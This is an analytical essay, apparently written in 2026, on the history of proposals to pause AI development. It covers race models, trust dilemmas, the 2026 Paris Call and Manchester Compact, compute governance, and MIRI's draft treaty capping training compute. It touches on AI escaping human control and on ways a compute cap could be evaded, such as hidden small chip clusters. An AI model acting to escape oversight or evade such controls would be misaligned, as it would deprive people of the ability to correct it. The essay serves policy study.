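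The case for delay depends on alignment researchers being able to make progress without more capable systems to study. A commenter on one of Wei Dai's posts doubted this, saying that nobody could have designed provably secure online banking before the internet existed. Bostrom similarly assumed in 2026 that safety research speeds up once AGI exists. If they are right, a pause in 2010 would have given researchers much more time but led to little progress on alignment.

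### Waiting for more wisdom

Extra time might also help if it means that wiser people make the decisions. Brian Tomasik, whose main concern is preventing suffering, argued for this in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013). Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon coined the term "differential intellectual progress" to extend Bostrom's idea of differential technological development to thinking in general. Tomasik asks the reader to imagine medieval people rushing to the verge of building AGI. Their institutions and beliefs would have improved along the way, but they would have missed centuries of moral and political learning, and he expects they would have made worse choices than we would.

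His main question was whether humanity gains more wisdom from each step of economic growth when the steps come slowly. He suspected that it does, and compared this to slow-growing crystals having fewer defects. But he also listed reasons for doubt. Growth can encourage trade, democracy and peace, and if conditions are fairly good now, waiting might mean building AGI during another cold war. He called the overall effect of growth "unclear."

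He also warned that if only careful people slowed down, careless people could take the lead. But he guessed that the United States slowing down without China would do far less harm than faster technological progress worldwide.

In *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011), Wei Dai suggested that building a friendly AI probably takes more intelligence than building an unfriendly one, and that humans seemed "just barely smart enough" to build the unfriendly kind. If both claims are true, people who try to build a friendly AI will probably fail, and may help somebody else build the dangerous kind. Wei Dai proposed instead using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people with the ability of the mathematician John von Neumann, and reducing other dangers until they grew up, for example by "attempting to delay all significant AI efforts."

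Wei Dai's post explicitly suggested delaying AI, more than a decade before the 2023 letter. Commenters replied that unfriendly AI would probably arrive before the geniuses did, and that clever people might choose to speed AI up. Wei Dai quoted an earlier paper in which Yudkowsky took the opposite view, writing that "it would be difficult to convince me to slow down." Yudkowsky thought holding back from friendly AI would help in few situations, and would make no difference or do harm in many. The post mentions the delay only as an example in brackets and doesn't explain how to carry it out.

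The philosopher Toby Ord proposed by far the longest wait. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), he suggested that humanity should first reach a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. It could then enter a "long reflection," a period for working out what kind of future is best before doing anything irreversible. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested that this might last a million years. One risk of waiting that long is that people's values could drift as far from today's as a badly aligned machine's might be.

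Ord's long reflection would begin only after humanity has reached safety. It is easy to mistake for a proposal to pause AI, but it does not cover how to get through the dangerous period first. MIRI's 2017 plan also put safety before reflection. A reader could fully agree that reflection is valuable and still want to build AGI soon.

### Why the advice was not to speed AI up

This was partly because small groups had limited resources. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, one commenter noted that friendly AI research was so small that even a little more money or talent would matter more than a fairly large change in the pace of AI as a whole. If ten people worked on alignment and ten thousand on making AI more capable, hiring ten more alignment researchers would double their field, while persuading ten capabilities researchers to quit would shrink that field by only 0.1 per cent. A government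 could have reduced the number of capabilities researchers much more, but these writers were mostly advising individuals and donors.

Their questions suited that audience, because people could act on the answers without getting anyone else to agree. Yudkowsky asked whether a good person should avoid chances to speed up the world economy. He added a note to say that he was not recommending deliberate attempts to slow it, which he thought would have very little effect and often be risky. Tomasik wanted to know whether to encourage his cousin to study electrical engineering or physics and philosophy, and his argument led him to slightly favour physics and philosophy.

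Wei Dai came closest to asking for more. In *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* (2012), he argued that any AI progress is bad if it brings the deadline closer without helping to solve the problem. When asked what should follow, he proposed persuading AI researchers to speak against progress, steering the most promising ones into other careers, and making the argument to funding agencies and policymakers. He had already turned down offers to co-author papers on his work in decision theory. But he said he did not expect to stop AI progress and only hoped to "slow it down some."

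He also couldn't say which work a halt should cover. When another participant asked whether statistics, speech recognition or self-driving cars counted as AI progress, he agreed that there was no natural dividing line and that his argument could apply to computer hardware too. Any AI researcher could reasonably ask why the critics had singled them out.

The critics' own plans to build AI were another obstacle. Someone, probably Wei Dai himself, replied under his 2011 post that it is hard to campaign against AI while trying to build one. A commenter in 2012 thought that asking everyone else to give up the technology "AND LET US DEVELOP IT" would look completely hypocritical, and suggested splitting the organisation, at least cosmetically, into an activist group and a development team.

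## Why did most of the field think a pause would fail or do harm?

Many people who agreed that more time would help still saw no point in asking for a pause. They expected rivals to carry on, or thought that only the most careful developers would stop.

### Racing teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety competing teams would give up in order to finish first. Their model has only a few parts:

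- Each of n teams has some capability c, which can fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ with equal probability.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
- That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team counts its own success as 1, a disaster as 0 and a rival's success as 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. At 0 it does not mind who succeeds, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

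A large μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose two teams, with μ and e both equal to 1, have chosen the same safety level s, and neither knows its own or the other's capability. If one team lowers its safety level by one percentage point, its chance of finishing first rises by one point. Finishing first is worth s, so the team gains 0.01 × s. But it would have won half the time anyway, and each of those wins is now one point more likely to end in disaster, so it also loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss whenever s is above one half. Both teams therefore keep cutting safety until s reaches one half, and the first AI causes a disaster 50 per cent of the time.

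This resting point is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. With n teams, the safety level settles at μ/(en), or at 1 if that figure is higher. Other formulas in the paper cover teams that know their own capability, or everybody's. Together they give these chances of disaster:

| Case | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
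|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely, and more teams usually do. The exception is that extra teams can make the race safer if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can also make the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by gambling, and a leader that can see a rival just behind will cut its precautions to stay in front. This is a problem for a pause because inspectors who check compliance also learn how far each side has got. If the agreement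 then collapsed, the race would resume between better-informed teams.

Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, and thought that teams might then agree to take fewer risks. But no team in their model can decline to build, and one always finishes, so the model can't be used to judge whether a pause would last.

### Treaties between states

Two years earlier, Shulman and Armstrong had asked whether states could escape such a race by treaty. They thought states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons. The world can live with one more nuclear power, because deterrence has been stable and the existing powers protect their allies. With AI, they feared an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems faster and faster. Any state that set one off would expose all the others to an accident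 or to military domination. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs over a span of 19 years, but in an intelligence explosion a lead of a few months might amount to many generations of technology.

They also thought an AI treaty would be much harder to enforce than a nuclear one. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large equipment. AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch both throughout each country. Other states can punish a country that cheats on a nuclear treaty, but a country whose secret AI project succeeded might be too strong to punish. AI also brings large economic benefits long before it becomes dangerous.

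Shulman and Armstrong concluded that an outright ban would seem to require strong evidence of very high risk in the near term. In 2011 there was no such evidence to show a government, so their analysis was a good reason not to campaign for a ban yet, though not a reason to rule one out later. They were more hopeful about agreements to develop AI slowly and share the benefits.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

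People often describe an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued in December 2022 that the comparison does not hold if the AI may kill its builder.

In her version of an arms race, a player who builds loses one unit, but a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. Building is always the better choice. She then added a chance that building by either player destroys everything both have. If that chance is 50 per cent, a player who builds alone loses one unit on average, so it is better to hold back as long as the other player does. If the other player builds, a player loses ten units by holding back and an average of six by building, so building is still better.

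The same payoffs give a rule for any level of danger. If the chance of destruction is below 45 per cent, each player should build no matter what. Between 45 and 90 per cent, each should do what the other does, and above 90 per cent neither should ever build. Grace warned that she had made the payoffs up, and the thresholds depend on them. Still, the pattern is uncomfortable for the field, because the people who thought AI most likely to kill everyone had the least reason to think the race was worth winning.

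Grace's friends replied that if a rival is going to build AI anyway, and one's own side would do somewhat better things with it, racing could be worthwhile even for a small chance of survival. Grace made a spreadsheet to test such cases. In one, unaligned AGI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into speed, and the careful side loses all chance of coming first if it works only on safety. The careful side should still work only on safety, because half of what it learns makes the rival's system safer too. That result would probably change if the rival ignored other people's safety research.

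Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, applied similar reasoning to the United States and China. They started from two premises that supporters of a race tend to hold: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care above all about their own survival. If both are true, a rival might well attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished. The AI would also have to improve extremely fast to give such an advantage, which would make it harder to control. Even a project that succeeded would give a few officials or executives enough power to overturn their own country's democracy. Each state would therefore prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would build it only for fear that the other was doing so.

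That makes the situation a trust dilemma, in which both states prefer mutual restraint but neither wants to be the only one holding back. Suppose each state values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, a race between them at 1 and holding back alone at 0. A state that thinks the other will hold back with probability p can expect 10p from restraint and 1 + p from racing, so restraint is better if p is more than one ninth. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone would be worth more than 10, and racing would be better whatever the value of p.

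Inspection could therefore be good enough even if it were far from perfect. Katzke and Futerman also think a superintelligence project would be hard to hide, at least while it requires enormous data centres. They see political will as a bigger obstacle than verification.

The paper's example shows how easily trust could fail. Suppose the United States considers Chinese superintelligence no better than extinction. It thinks that a superintelligence of its own would have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, and that China has a 20 per cent chance of building one if America does not. The United States then builds, because that is the smaller risk. A government that expects AI to bring mainly wealth is not in a trust dilemma. Before 2022 hardly any government had thought enough about superintelligence to hold either of the paper's premises, so campaigners would have had to persuade governments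 of both.

### Building it first

If rivals would not agree to stop, a careful group might still win the race and then stop everyone else. MIRI's 2017 strategy and Goertzel's AI nanny both relied on this possibility. Shulman and Armstrong had mentioned a milder version, in which states with an early lead use their AI systems to enforce safety rules and "go slow" on later steps. In her AI Impacts essay, Grace mocked the attitude she had met over the years. In her caricature, people try to design "a godlike super-AI of perfect goodness," work on it for a decade and a half, and give up. When others then suggest stopping the dangerous AI instead, the designers reply that coordinating so many people is unrealistic.

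The same plan helped to create the leading companies, as the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described in August 2022 in Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*. DeepMind's founders included Shane Legg, who had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Alexander guessed that the founders had hoped to gather the best researchers in one careful organisation that could take its time checking its work. OpenAI's founders also spoke of the danger, but they probably started a race by setting up a second company. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers later left to found Anthropic, which they presented as more careful still. Alexander wrote that most of the $580 million it raised came from people convinced by that pitch.

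In the race model, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent when nobody knows anyone's capability. A new company could therefore make the race more dangerous even if it was as careful as the existing ones.

The plan did leave room for a pause. Astral Codex Ten quotes Demis Hassabis of DeepMind as saying that, close to superintelligence, the best thing might be to "pause the pushing of the performance" and analyse the systems in minute detail, work he imagined the world's best mathematicians doing. A company with a long lead could do this without asking anyone. People who trusted such a company could leave the decision to it, and would have worried that a public campaign might slow it down and let others catch up.

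### "3 months or 2 years"

By September 2021 Yudkowsky no longer believed that a careful project could keep others from building AGI. In a chat that MIRI later published, he said that a handful of cooperating projects could not stop somebody else from building it and killing everyone "3 months or 2 years later." He said a handful of major governments could not stop this either, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

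He expected DeepMind to build AGI first and another group to follow within a year, unless a government stole the code sooner. If the second group was Anthropic, it might also hold back. But after two years the technology would start to reach Facebook's AI laboratory, intelligence agencies and hobbyists, and one of them would run it at full power. He thought the first group could not use its own AGI to prevent this, because aligning a system powerful enough to do so would take more time than the group had.

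One participant objected that this sounded like a failure of coordination, since humanity could not agree to leave AGI unbuilt. Yudkowsky replied that he had written fiction about a world that halted its computing industry and made powerful computers only in a single hidden base, but "Earth was never going to go down that route." He thought the remaining problem was technical, given any level of cooperation he found remotely plausible.

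His timetable is a strong argument against relying on a truce among three or four companies, but a much weaker one against an agreement between states, which he mostly dismissed without discussion. He did want some kinds of slowdown. He complained that researchers were using up the remaining time by publishing results for prestige, and he wanted laboratories to reward people who kept discoveries to themselves. But he saw no use in a few more months or years if everyone died at the end of them, and he doubted that public fear would push governments in a helpful direction.

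In a preface to the published chat, Yudkowsky accepted the researcher Andrew Critch's point that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling, because people who think coordination is impossible won't attempt it. He added that it was still better for the world to end a year later than immediately. In March 2023 he went much further, calling in *TIME* magazine for AI development to shut down. Katzke and Futerman quote his demand that countries "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He may have called for such an agreement without thinking it any more likely than before.

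Grace thought that even a couple of years of delay would be worth having, because some of the world's eight billion people might do something useful in that time. Relations between countries change often, and public opinion can change within weeks, as it did in February 2020 when the coronavirus was spreading. In her AI Impacts essay, she also accused the field of a double standard. The field had taken on the enormous task of designing a safe superintelligence before anyone built a dangerous one, yet it dismissed slowing AI down because that was hard. Her criticism of the reasoning seems right to me, though it leaves open how much delay a campaign could have won.

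### Restraint falls on the careful

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander predicted that shaming AI companies the way environmentalists shame oil companies would do the most harm to the companies most capable of shame, which in 2022 he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He asked whether readers would rather see OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook build it in 2044. American regulation might slow both, but he then asked whether readers would prefer China to build it in 2048. Alexander made up these dates, and he admitted that the answer might be different if the choice were between 2030 and 2060, because thirty more years could transform alignment research.

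A lot depends on how the less careful developer responds. In the earlier example of two hostile teams who do not know their capabilities, if one team commits itself to complete safety before the other chooses, the second gains such an advantage that it no longer needs to sacrifice much safety. Its best choice is a safety level of about 82 per cent, up from 50, and the overall chance of disaster falls from 50 per cent to about 12. Armstrong and colleagues did not work through this case, but the result follows from their assumptions.

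One of those assumptions is that every team understands the danger. Alexander worried about companies that did not, noting that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had called warnings about existential risk "irresponsible." A company that sees no danger has no reason to become more careful when a rival slows down, so the rival's restraint would give it the lead.

Alexander also thought a campaign would alienate the field's allies. The companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models, and most of the people who might join those teams were AI researchers who liked AI research. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, whom AI Impacts quotes, expected attempts at regulation to fail and to leave AI researchers thinking of safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites."

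Grace disliked people calling such a campaign "defecting" against the companies. AI researchers do not want to destroy the world either, and the median researcher in a survey gave AI a 5 to 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction. She agreed that the companies might retaliate, but thought this was a risk to weigh and did not make the campaign a betrayal. People outside the safety field had no such friendships to lose and could do the campaigning themselves. If American leaders were willing to slow down but feared that China would not, Chinese leaders were very well placed to propose that both should. Grace had recently written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia, and the hundred or so who answered seemed much like the Americans she dealt with.

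Alexander was less hostile to restraint than his choice between OpenAI and Facebook suggests. He imagined a coalition of trade unions, civil libertarians, conservatives who distrust technology and people worried about unfair algorithms. He was willing to let three large companies have a legal monopoly on AGI research if they were required to do it slowly. An agreement with China sounded "really hard" to him, but when AI policy specialists asked whether it was harder than alignment, he conceded the point.

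He has since argued that safety work will not make the United States fall behind China. According to the summary in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China and that safety rules would add at most 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training. A pause would cost far more than that, so his figures support regulation better than a pause.

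### Technologies that people did restrain

Many of these objections rest on the belief that nobody can hold back a valuable technology for long. Grace replied in AI Impacts with a list of technologies that she thought people had drastically slowed because of concerns about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering and a good deal of medical research. For example, she wrote that the American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide.

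She also thought economic pressure was weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though nobody was trying to prevent its development.

Among her examples, the brief gene-splicing moratorium of 1974 is especially close to a pause on AI. It worked without a treaty, but leading scientists in the field had asked for it. That makes it good evidence that scientists can stop when they are worried, but poor evidence that outsiders can stop them. Before 2022, most leading AI researchers were not asking for anything similar.

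Genetic manipulation of human beings is a better precedent for lasting restraint. Grace pointed out that countries have barely pursued it, even though they have no explicit agreement against it and it might make them more competitive. A participant in the MIRI chat had used the same example against Yudkowsky, saying that public disapproval must have slowed the research by more than three months. But a scientist in China used the gene-editing method CRISPR on babies, and went to prison for it. The norm survived because one violation did limited damage and the authorities could punish the offender, but punishment would come too late if a single unsafe superintelligence would be fatal.

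Governments find it easier to restrict something new, such as genetically modified crops in Europe, than something the whole economy relies on, such as fossil fuels. By that reasoning, a pause on advanced AI would have been easiest before 2022, when few businesses depended on the technology.

### Learning from stronger models

After the open letter of March 2023, some opponents of a pause argued mainly that alignment researchers, like other engineers, make complicated things safe by trying them out, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. A pause would have confined researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, which these opponents thought people could already align quite well. They added that something like a pause had already happened, because researchers had no general-purpose AI to study before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. They thought the theories from those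 years had done little to help align real systems.

Most of the field also expected that some countries would probably stay out of a pause and attract the least cautious researchers. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so developers might make a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. A world authority strong enough to prevent both problems might become a permanent tyranny.

Supporters of a pause answered that they wanted to use the time to set up international rules that would remain in force afterwards, not to stop briefly and then return to business as usual. Opponents replied that the rules might never arrive, and that a pause in only some countries could be worse than none. Tyranny is a danger with or without a pause, because the winner of a race to superintelligence might also have more power than anyone could check, as Katzke and Futerman warn.

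The point about research before 2020 is a much weaker objection to a pause in 2023 than to one in 2010. By 2023, alignment researchers had models that nobody understood well, and they could have spent years studying them without building stronger ones.

Grace considered the related argument that if the world can pause AI development for only a limited time, it may be better to save the pause until researchers have nearly dangerous systems to examine. She thought waiting could make an agreement easier to reach, because of fear of AI, or harder, because companies and governments will have more money and prestige at stake.

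### Talks in 2026

Governments now openly discuss loss of control over AI, though their recent proposals stop well short of a pause. On 9 November 2026 the French presidency published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which begins by affirming a shared interest in building advanced AI that is safe, useful and "widely available to all." The version on the Government of the Netherlands' website, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

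Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed Macron's Paris Call, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacked teeth. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

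Three weeks later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office described his plan for a "Manchester Compact," which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 G20 presidency. Under the compact, people would be able to tell when an AI system was going wrong and step in. Developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how they managed those risks.

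Burnham's first condition may be hard to meet unless developers stop building stronger systems, though he did not ask them to. Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in the ways developers now try to keep AI safe, and says nobody has firmly proved that these would hold up in stronger systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A government that insisted on human control and took this assessment literally would have to hold developers back until such proof existed. The G20 includes the United States and China, so Britain will have to win over two governments that did not sign in Paris.

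## Is computing power a bottleneck that a pause could use?

Inspectors can enforce a pause only if there is something they can find and count. In AI the obvious candidate is chips, which are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. But around 2010, many people who worried about AGI expected powerful computers to be cheap and plentiful long before anyone knew how to build an AGI. If they were right, controlling chips would achieve very little.

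### Waiting for an insight

The old view started from comparisons with the brain. People who trusted Moravec's low estimate of the brain's computing power could conclude that the supercomputers of 2012 were already powerful enough and that only an insight into how to program them was missing. A small team could have that insight anywhere, without buying unusual equipment, so inspectors would find its work hard to detect.

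Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined a popular argument that predicted the arrival of human-level AI mainly from hardware progress. According to that argument, more computing power than the human brain has would become cheap within several decades. The right software would follow within another two decades, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060.

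The second step was the weak one, as Sandberg (2010) explained in *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post he wrote the day after he and Shulman presented the work at a conference. Better hardware had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but new software had often helped more. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically.

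Sandberg suspected that AI still needed a series of rare inventions, and that researchers could not speed these up much because each experiment had to finish before the next could begin, so ten thousand people working for one year probably could not beat a thousand people working for ten. Yudkowsky later made a similar argument about friendly AI only, whereas Sandberg applied it to AI of any kind.

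### Why a late arrival would be more sudden

Sandberg was most worried about what would happen once the software worked. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI appears as soon as somebody can afford a big enough computer. It uses nearly all of its makers' computing power, so they cannot run many more copies until they get more machines. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* adds that powerful AI would stay rare for a while in this case because it would be so expensive. If software is the limit, hardware keeps getting cheaper for years after it is good enough. When the last insight comes, the AI's owners can run a great many copies at once, or one copy much faster.

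Suppose a human-level AI needs $10 million of hardware in 2030, and the price halves every two years. If the software is ready in 2030, $10 million buys enough hardware for one copy. If the software takes until 2050, the price will have halved ten times, and the same money will buy enough for 1,024 copies.

By this arithmetic, a ten-year pause on AI research that left chipmakers free to carry on would multiply the number of copies by 32, as would a ten-year delay for any other reason. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently that AI would arrive both late and smoothly. He also thought a sudden arrival was dangerous, since most societies would be unprepared and there would be little time to make the machines docile. Anyone who accepted his argument therefore had a reason to oppose a pause on software, even if governments could enforce it.

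A pause that also covered hardware would avoid the problem. Sandberg mentioned "perhaps even deliberate slowing of Moore's law", the trend of chips doubling in capacity about every two years. But he expected few people to prepare for a breakthrough that seemed unlikely, and he asked who would want to slow down Moore's law. He also suggested removing the obstacles to AI software early, which he thought very hard, or speeding up research on simulating human brains.

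His conclusion follows from his premise, but the premise looks much weaker now. Researchers had studied neural networks for decades before 2012, when a network trained on graphics chips won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The billionfold growth in hardware since 1970 had been spread across everybody's computers, with very little going into any single AI program. People had not yet tried training one network on a great deal of hardware.

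### A few very expensive factories

Gwern Branwen's *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012) answered Sandberg's question about who could slow hardware down. It argued that governments could, because a small number of enormous factories make the most advanced chips. Branwen cited Berglas's earlier proposal to regulate hardware, but explained in much more detail why regulation might work.

Fewer than 14 companies made most of the world's chips when he wrote. Twenty manufacturers could make chips with features 130 nanometres wide, an old standard, but only five could make them with features of 22 or 20 nanometres. A new factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010. The Taiwanese company TSMC was planning one for more than $26 billion, roughly the cost of the Manhattan Project in modern money, and a factory on that scale is hard to hide from the government of the country it is in.

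Branwen expected readers to object that regulation would drive chip production into smaller factories. He replied that the savings from scale were so large that small factories could not make advanced chips cheaply. If producers did move to them, prices would rise and progress would slow, which was the regulator's aim. He also noted that Moore's law had held for more than 60 years with government subsidies, so its steady record did not show that it could continue if governments opposed it.

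He did not advocate doing this. More expensive processors would hurt poor countries, and he said that justifying the policy would take a far more solid case than he could make. He was also thinking mainly of brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a brain on a computer. The estimates he cited of the computing power required ranged from 10^18 to 10^43 operations a second, which supercomputers would reach between 2019 and 2111. He thought an AGI written from scratch might need far less, so controlling chips might not stop it.

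### Compute becomes the limit

During the 2010s developers found that they could get better AI by buying more compute. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (May 2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling about every three and a half months. Growth later slowed a little. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, reports that compute grew 350-million-fold over thirteen years, doubling roughly every six months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts recent growth for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year. If that lasts until 2030, developers will be able to train such models with about 3,000 times as much compute as today.

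Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model's "loss", a score for how badly it predicts the next word, falls in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the compute used for training. A tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Relationships like this are called scaling laws. A company could use small experiments to forecast how well a much larger model would predict text, and then decide whether to pay for it.

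This was nearly the reverse of the picture from 2010. Progress no longer depended on a brilliant new idea, and each further step cost much more than the last. A developer who wanted the best model needed thousands of specialised chips. But a lower loss does not show what a model will be able to do, and scaling laws hold only if the training method and data quality stay the same.

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Heim and colleagues say the controls are meant to hamper the training of frontier models, which may require tens of thousands of chips working together. They suggest that the United States could do this more narrowly by exporting chips that connect at high speed to only a few others, though nobody has made such chips yet. The controls showed that a government could use the chip industry's concentration much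 as Branwen had described. But the United States was trying to hold back a rival, and it did not limit what its own companies could train.

By 2024 the idea had a name, compute governance, and a substantial literature. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper with nineteen authors, several of them at OpenAI, points out that people can easily copy and share data, algorithms and trained models, whereas hardware is tangible. In their summary of it, Heim and colleagues list four reasons why governments can control compute:

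- Large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them.
- A government can keep chips away from a particular user, which is very hard to do with an algorithm.
- Regulators can count chips and measure what they can do.
- A handful of companies, and sometimes only one, dominate each of several key steps in production.

Some of the compute policies Heim and colleagues describe would suit a pause. Governments could buy a large reserve of compute and release it faster or slower to adjust the pace of AI progress. Several parties could also share control of a "start switch" for the riskiest training runs, similar to the locks on nuclear weapons, so that no party could start one alone. Heim and colleagues warn that the same powers could help an authoritarian government, and they want regulators to exempt small-scale computing.

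The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly concludes that, because compute is concentrated, a verification system would need the agreement of relatively few players. It compares checks on AI developers to those that airlines already make on passengers and banks on their customers.

Lawmakers have used compute more modestly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* records that the European Union's AI Act and a 2023 American executive order, since withdrawn, both set thresholds for training compute. Crossing a threshold brought extra duties, such as reporting or testing, but neither threshold capped the compute a developer could use.

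### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI, which in 2017 had hoped that one careful project would build AGI first, now wants governments to stop every such project. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty on its behalf. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence until people could build it safely, possibly for decades. Its main limits are as follows:

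- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval in advance, and inspectors monitor them.
- Smaller runs need no permission.
- Developers may go on using models that already exist, even larger ones, but may spend no more than 10^23 operations on training them further.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

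The cap is well below what leading developers use. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and a run at the cap would cost only about a million dollars. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says the cap is this low mainly because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance.

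To enforce the limits, intelligence agencies and police would first have to find existing chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. The coalition would then track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring devices that could show whether somebody was training a new model or running an old one.

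The limit of 16 chips makes it slow to reach the cap on training. An H100 can perform about 10^15 useful operations a second, so 16 of them would take about 730 days to reach 10^24 operations. MIRI hopes somebody would notice a secret run that long. But a hidden group of 160 chips could finish in 73 days, and MIRI admits that inspectors probably can't reliably detect groups as small as 16.

The agreement would also have to cover nearly everybody. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

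The most controversial part of the draft is a ban on some research. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but they think a cap on compute would fail without the ban. Methods improve steadily, so each year a developer can reach the same result with less compute. Occasionally a single invention brings a large improvement at once. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was worth around two years of ordinary progress. Somebody may also discover a different approach to AI that needs far fewer chips. They think inspectors could enforce the ban, partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research.

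People gave similar reasons around 2010 for thinking that chips would not be the bottleneck. Estimates from that period put the brain at between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain performs between 10^23 and 10^26 operations by the age of thirty. MIRI's cap falls inside that range, so a training run within the cap might be enough to produce a human-level AI if somebody invented a way for machines to learn as efficiently as people do. The comparison is very rough, but MIRI is right to regard its number as a gamble based on present methods.

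### What a cap is worth after five years

Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that let developers get the same result with less compute. Most estimates also include improvements in training data. If the compute needed for a given result halves every d months, then after five years a fixed cap on compute is equivalent to a cap 2^(60/d) times as large today. That is about 6 times as large if the halving time is 24 months, and about 180 times if it is 8 months. Recent estimates cover a much wider range.

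A well-known 2024 study found that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell threefold a year. Its lead author, Anson Ho, now thinks that is too slow. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho (2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Aaron Scher (2025), in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, expects about twentyfold. The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates, some for training models and one for running them, and arrived at about 2.5-fold a year. One of the four, which counted only improvements that help equally at every scale of computing, was far lower than the others.

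| Estimate | Yearly gain | Time to double | Worth of a fixed cap after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's lowest source | 1.09 times | 7.7 years | 1.6 times |
| Low end of Ho's range | 2 times | 12 months | 32 times |
| Tadepalli's pooled figure | 2.5 times | 9 months | 100 times |
| Study from 2024 | 3 times | 7.6 months | 240 times |
| Ho's best guess | 10 times | 3.6 months | 100,000 times |
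| Scher's expectation | 20 times | 2.8 months | 3.2 million times |

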